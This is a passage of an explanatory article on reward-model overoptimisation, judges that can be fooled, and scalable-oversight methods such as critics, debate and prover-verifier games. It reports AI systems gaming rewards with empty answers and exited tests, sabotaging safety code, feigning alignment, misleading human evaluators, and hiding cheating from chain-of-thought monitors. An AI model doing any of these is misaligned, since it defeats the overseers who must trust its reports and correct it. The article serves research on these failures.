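Measuring this effect with human judges would take a huge number of ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used these comparisons to train and test smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against a proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

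They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised generator $\pi$ has moved from the original generator $\pi_0$:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The average is over the answers $y$ that the optimised generator gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the optimised generator always gives the same answer, which the original gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

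For best-of-N selection, the divergence depends only on $N$, provided that no two answers tie. Let $u$ be the share of the original generator's answers that score below the chosen one. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at that rank by $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ answers is $-1/N$, which gives

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

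For $N = 16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Even 60,000 answers give only about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the gold score under best-of-N selection. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the original generator is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, the gain has disappeared.

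Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing from only 16 answers gains 0.99, and choosing from 60,000 gains 1.16. In this example, stopping at 16 answers gives up about a fifth of the peak gain but saves most of the computation.

The researchers chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the result well when they tested it on 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much each method has optimised.

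Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. That last result is weak evidence because it comes from only two generator sizes.

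The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels. With real people, there is a further gap between the answers they choose and the ones they would want if they knew more, because a wrong answer can persuade them. Gao and colleagues also thought their generators were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

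### What later experiments added

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports it in methods such as DPO, which train the generator directly on preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select answers at run time.

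A judge can have a tiny average error and still fail under heavy selection. Suppose it scores every answer perfectly except for one kind of worthless answer, which the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts and the judge ranks above everything else. A program that draws one answer will almost never return it. A program that draws 10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing it at least once, and will then choose it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a general version, in which the worst-case loss from best-of-N selection is at least proportional to

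$$\min\{1, \varepsilon\sqrt{N}\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's typical error. Halving the error therefore allows four times as many answers before the guaranteed loss reaches the same level. The proof concerns specially constructed cases, and many real judges will do better.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain rose roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required far more data than the last.

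This growth is clearly slower than $\sqrt{M}$, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better when the researchers added random noise to the labels. The experiments also used a model in place of people.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some overrated answers contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and checked whether the two answers agreed. The generator's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

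Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted four of the responses on questions from several subjects. The last column gives the results for a judge that the researchers trained to resist this trick.

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 49.7% | 76.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
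| A colon | 49.2% | 77.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0% | 73.0% | 28.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5% | 59.8% | 23.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Larger judges were often easier to fool. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten responses 51.4% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted them only 9.0% of the time. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote among several judgements, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the prompt helped substantially, perhaps because some judges had been solving the problem themselves instead of comparing the two answers.

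Newer judges can have equally strange flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.8-27B, both released in 2026, on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 84.7% of the problems, but almost never accepted any of 13 other suspicious responses. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 responses on at most 1.5% of the problems.

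A flaw in the judge affects training only if the generator produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's false acceptance rate for a pattern by how often the generator produces that pattern and by the number of answers in each training step. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in 0.1% of answers yields about 0.2 undeserved rewards. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time but that appears in 3% of answers yields about 4.6, so the generator should learn it first.

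Their 1.5-billion-parameter generator almost never wrote such patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14), and it did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps of ordinary training. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The generator then exploited its judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of them.

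All 12 runs used hard problems. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group, and on a hard problem an accepted cheat may be the only answer that gets a reward. The average cheat counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. If this holds for larger models, a generator is most likely to learn to cheat on problems it can rarely solve otherwise.

### One model as writer and grader

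A generator can exploit its judge without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 rewrote 23 college application essays five times, using its own feedback and scores. Three people graded each version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell for the last version. Grammar and punctuation was the only area in which both the people and the model found continuing improvement.

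Another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores were close to the human ones, so a general bias toward the model's own writing does not explain the inflation. When the writer and grader were given different amounts of the history, the gap between the model's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and grader to misread the criteria in the same way.

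Hiding some of the history from the grader is therefore an easy precaution. Consistent with this, Aletheia's verifier caught more mistakes when it examined a solution separately from the reasoning behind it. But the copy that graded like a person never gave feedback, so the writer could not adapt to it.

With GPT-4, the scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of writing.

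### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat made a test program exit early, as if every test had passed. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, including sabotaging code for AI safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

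Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, although the model still cheated. The researchers took this to mean that the model's broader behaviour depended on whether it had learned to classify cheating as wrong. Because they had supplied the information about cheats, the study shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does in ordinary training.

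A generator may also investigate its scorer directly. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the evaluation organisation METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Using several judges

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors that they don't share. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance of the error by 40%, and adding more models can never cut it by more than 50%. Optimisation then pushes the generator towards the errors that most of the models make.

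*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles help in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles help, and that they worked better when each member had its own pre-training run than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

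*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a generator that learned grade-school mathematics from the judgements of language models, without an answer key. With one judge, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

### Retraining the judge

If the generator moves away from the judge's training data, developers can collect new labels on its latest answers and train the judge again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the generator covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

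$$\beta d\log k.$$

A second stage adds $0.69\beta d$, while an eleventh adds only $0.10\beta d$. This calculation assumes that each new reward model works as well for the current generator as the first did for the original. New labels must also come from a reliable source, which Chen and Pan's image judge lacked because it labelled its own training images.

Retraining works well against a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though none of them appeared in the new data. Their agreement with people on ordinary answers remained high. The larger of the two judges still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one set of questions.

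A generator can exploit another flaw in its judge after developers fix one. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the generator had exploited first. In both, the generator began exploiting a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run. *RL Tango* proposes training the generator and verifier together to address the weaknesses of a fixed verifier, but joint training also needs a trustworthy source of labels.

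### Limiting the optimisation

Training usually penalizes the generator for moving away from its original version, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked no better than stopping the training early. With or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

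Either way, someone must decide how far is too far. Aouad and colleagues tackle this with a theoretical model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt, then the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

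Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original generator can't raise this ceiling. Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the useful limit is about 4.1 nats, equivalent to choosing from about 165 answers, and the gain is at most 2.9 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 answers, and the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 45%.

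In practice nobody knows $p$, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a limit than for setting one. If a limit has worked well for one dataset, ten times as much data would justify raising it by about 2.3 nats. Sampling human ratings during optimisation is still the most direct way to find out whether quality has started to fall.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring subtracts points from answers the judge is likely to misjudge, such as those unlike its training data. In the table of five answers, if D lost 2 points for being unusual, its score would fall to 7 and the program would choose B instead. This approach reverses Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which rewarded a controller for finding situations its world model couldn't predict.

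*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested pessimistic scoring on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-N selection but kept improving with pessimistic scoring.

Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that a generator trained on an ordinary estimate of people's preferences can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The result holds only if the preference data cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough. Without that coverage, a correct proof that uses an unfamiliar method could lose points just as nonsense does. Grade-school problems rarely need such methods, so they are a poor test of how serious this problem is.

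## Do generator and critic pairs make AI systems easier or harder to align?

An AI system is aligned if it does what people want, including in situations that nobody tested. Training a generator against a judge can lead it away from what people want, but a good critic can help people notice when this has happened.

### How training in pairs could go wrong

In practice, the judge's score becomes the generator's goal, so over-optimising that score is an alignment problem too. For example, a generator trained against a safety judge learns to produce outputs that the judge scores highly, which may not make the generator safe.

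If both models are learning, they can drift together. Suppose a company trains a writing assistant and a judge on each other's outputs, and the judge scores flattering replies slightly higher. The assistant becomes more flattering, so the judge's next batch of examples contains more flattery, and the judge learns to treat it as normal. The scores stay high and the two models keep agreeing, so detecting the drift requires comparing the pair with an outside standard, as Chen and Pan did with their image judge.

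The real images used to train a GAN give it an outside standard. Some researchers have proposed a similar standard for a judge of AI behaviour, which would learn from a fixed set of examples that people approve of and a growing set of bad examples from the generator. But many different judges could fit the same examples, and training is not guaranteed to produce one that matches people's values.

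A generator and critic in a closed loop can gain ability without human examples or review. AlphaZero did this in board games, and the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training used no new expert labels. This gives people fewer chances to notice what a system is learning. Exact checks exist for some mathematics but not for honesty, so a system's abilities could improve much faster than its alignment.

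Finally, a generator can learn to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts. If only a reward model accepts them, people may still reject them at a glance, but human review is no longer a safeguard if the answers also convince people.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a generator for answers that people would probably approve of. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then compared their judgements with the truth.

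In one task, the small model Llama-2-7B answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies.

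In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had too little data to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded the generator for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
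|---|---|---|---|
| Change in people's approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

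The question-answering model made up evidence even before RLHF, but evaluators found the evidence it made up afterward more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. After RLHF, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so the students relied on running tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

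The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models are small and old, and evaluators with more time might have caught most of the mistakes. The result for programs is less certain because it comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant. But developers often collect quick judgements from untrained users, who would probably be easier to mislead than these evaluators. Training would favour a convincing style whether or not the models intended to mislead anyone, and the experiment doesn't show that they did.

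### Why judges might generalise better than generators

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that a system's alignment will probably carry over to new situations better than its abilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Many alignment researchers fear the opposite.

He points out that developers can often build a useful reward model by adding a small component to a language model, whereas training a system to act well takes much more effort. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human discussion about values, and he thinks their ethical judgements are not obviously worse than people's. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults find criticising a policy much easier than designing a better one.

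A critic that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually lose little. A system that has to act can't always be this cautious, because it must sometimes explore unfamiliar options to achieve anything.

This is a strong argument against the idea that advanced systems will fail to understand what people value, but a weaker reason to trust a reward model during training. The small component works because it draws on everything the larger model has learned, so it can also reproduce that model's mistakes. Millidge also accepts that a generator could exploit flaws in its judge, particularly if the generator is much more powerful and nothing limits the optimisation.

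### Can people check work they could not do?

One plan for aligning advanced AI is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research and have people check it. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment theory, disagree about whether people could do the checking.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, compares delegating alignment research to shopping. If he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would expect to find flaws he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. People who delegate alignment research would have the same problem, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

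Putting more effort into checking doesn't always help. In the discussion below his post, Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their part correctly. If it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part caused the failure. A client who hires a programmer could ask for a formal proof that the code meets a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code. Wentworth also argues that one hidden flaw could make a system unsafe. If safety depends on whether the system is deceiving its developers, and they can't check that, checking everything else won't make it safe.

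Christiano thinks checking is much easier than doing in almost every field of research. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Reviewers can also send back anything they can't follow, just as a verifier can reject programs it can't prove will halt.

His case relies most on critics. It can be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone points it out. People could therefore use one AI system to find mistakes in another's work, then check the reported mistakes themselves. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument about large programs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

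Wentworth replies that if some flaws are hard to recognise even when a critic points them out, people would rarely learn that those flaws existed. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare. A critic may also have no objections left while the program still has flaws.

The history of the four-colour theorem gives some support to both sides. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in 1890. Others could then confirm the mistake, as Christiano would expect. But it took 11 years for a critic to find it, even though Kempe wasn't trying to hide anything.

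The two sides disagree partly about what each needs to prove. Wentworth describes Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy, but others familiar with Christiano's work object that he claims only that checking is easier than doing the task. For example, a buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws would probably do worse at building one. This relative ease is a good reason to delegate if mistakes are tolerable, but it is less reassuring if one undetected mistake could be disastrous.

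### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a paper from OpenAI, tests whether critics help people. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code.

To produce training data for CriticGPT, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward for CriticGPT, so the critic is itself a generator trained against a learned judge.

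Contractors preferred critiques by models to those by human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with added bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the added bugs than the reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. The researchers estimate that matching CriticGPT's performance without its special training would take about 30 times as much pre-training computation, though they call the extrapolation naive.

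CriticGPT raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. A longer list of problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing one based on its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. They didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

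In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some reviewers started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were no more comprehensive but contained fewer false alarms, so the people seem to have helped mainly by removing bad objections. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

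The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers about as low a rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some reviewers may also have given the critiques too much weight.

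OpenAI's study used short code samples and didn't test whether better reviews led to a better generator. The researchers warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the training data, which a generator might learn to exploit. The bugs also came from people or from an ordinary model. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping evaluators hasn't tested its methods on misleading mistakes like those in their study.

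### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a generator to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used a generator, called the prover, and a smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family.

The prover is instructed either to be "helpful" and write a correct solution, or to be "sneaky" and write a wrong solution that looks correct. The verifier gives each solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is, and an answer key shows whether it is correct. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with $v$.

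For example, the reward could be $1 + v$ for a solution that fits the role, where $v$ is the verifier's score, and 0 for one that doesn't. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution scored at 0.9 would earn 1.9, one scored at 0.2 would earn 1.2, and a correct solution would earn nothing.

In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones by training on solutions from earlier provers. The prover then learns to write solutions that the new verifier accepts. The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the verifier, and the helpful ones have to be clear enough to pass as the verifier gets stricter.

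In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier accepts all its solutions, and no prover of the same kind can make the verifier accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this outcome corresponds exactly to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response. The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training language models will reach the equilibrium.

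The table compares the resulting provers. The human judges had limited time for each solution.

| Training | Accuracy | How well people could check the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Lowest | Well |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | Highest | Poorly |
| Prover-verifier game, helpful role | In between | Well |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, which made up for part of the loss. The verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

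Solutions that a small model could check more easily were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging. If this holds for harder problems, developers could use weak models as stand-ins for people when training stronger ones. However, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process also trained a model to mislead them. The process relied throughout on an answer key, which doesn't exist for the problems where people most need help.

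### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, since an opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can confirm.

Early results were mixed. As Kirchner and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that models optimised only to be persuasive could help both people and weaker models judge correctly. After a debate, people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

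In the study by Wen and colleagues, which used questions from the same collection, more persuasive answers made people less accurate. The presence of an opponent may explain the difference. If both sides become more persuasive, the side with the right answer may gain more because the passage contains better evidence for it. But Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the passage and relied on quotations that a program had verified, so the comparison isn't direct.

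A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that its honest opponent knows it is flawed but can't find the flaw. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate that addresses this. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Debates between language models may not meet those assumptions.

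### Training against a deception detector

Some people have suggested using a GAN-like contest to train a model to be honest. The generator would earn reward for completing tasks and lose reward whenever a discriminator detected deception. The discriminator would train on tasks where a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, and it might also have access to the generator's reasoning or internal activity.

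The main objection is that the generator can avoid the penalty by hiding its deception better. Suppose an honest answer earns 6 points, a deceptive one earns 10, and the penalty for getting caught is 8. If the discriminator catches 90% of deceptive answers, deception earns an average of 2.8 points, which is less than honesty earns. If the generator finds a kind of deception that the discriminator catches only 30% of the time, the average rises to 7.6 points, which is more than honesty earns. Reinforcement learning will favour this kind of deception whenever the generator produces it. GANs are trained to produce fakes that the discriminator can't detect, and training a generator against a discriminator that penalises deception could likewise produce deception that the discriminator can't detect.

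Detectors may also fail on deception that arises by accident. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers used one on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it separated good programs from bad ones with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. When Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on their programming model, it did little better than chance, possibly because this model had learned to write convincing programs without any internal sign that they were wrong.

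Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence of concealment in 2025. During training on programming tasks, a model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat, so another model could catch it by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The graders then can't reward reasoning for appearing harmless, so the reasoning is more likely to remain useful to the people and programs that monitor it. Training could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, and rewarding answers that look honest could change both. Developers could also undermine the practice by retraining a model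 each time a monitor finds a problem and stopping only when it finds none. This would select for models whose problems the monitor can't detect, even though its output was never part of the reward.
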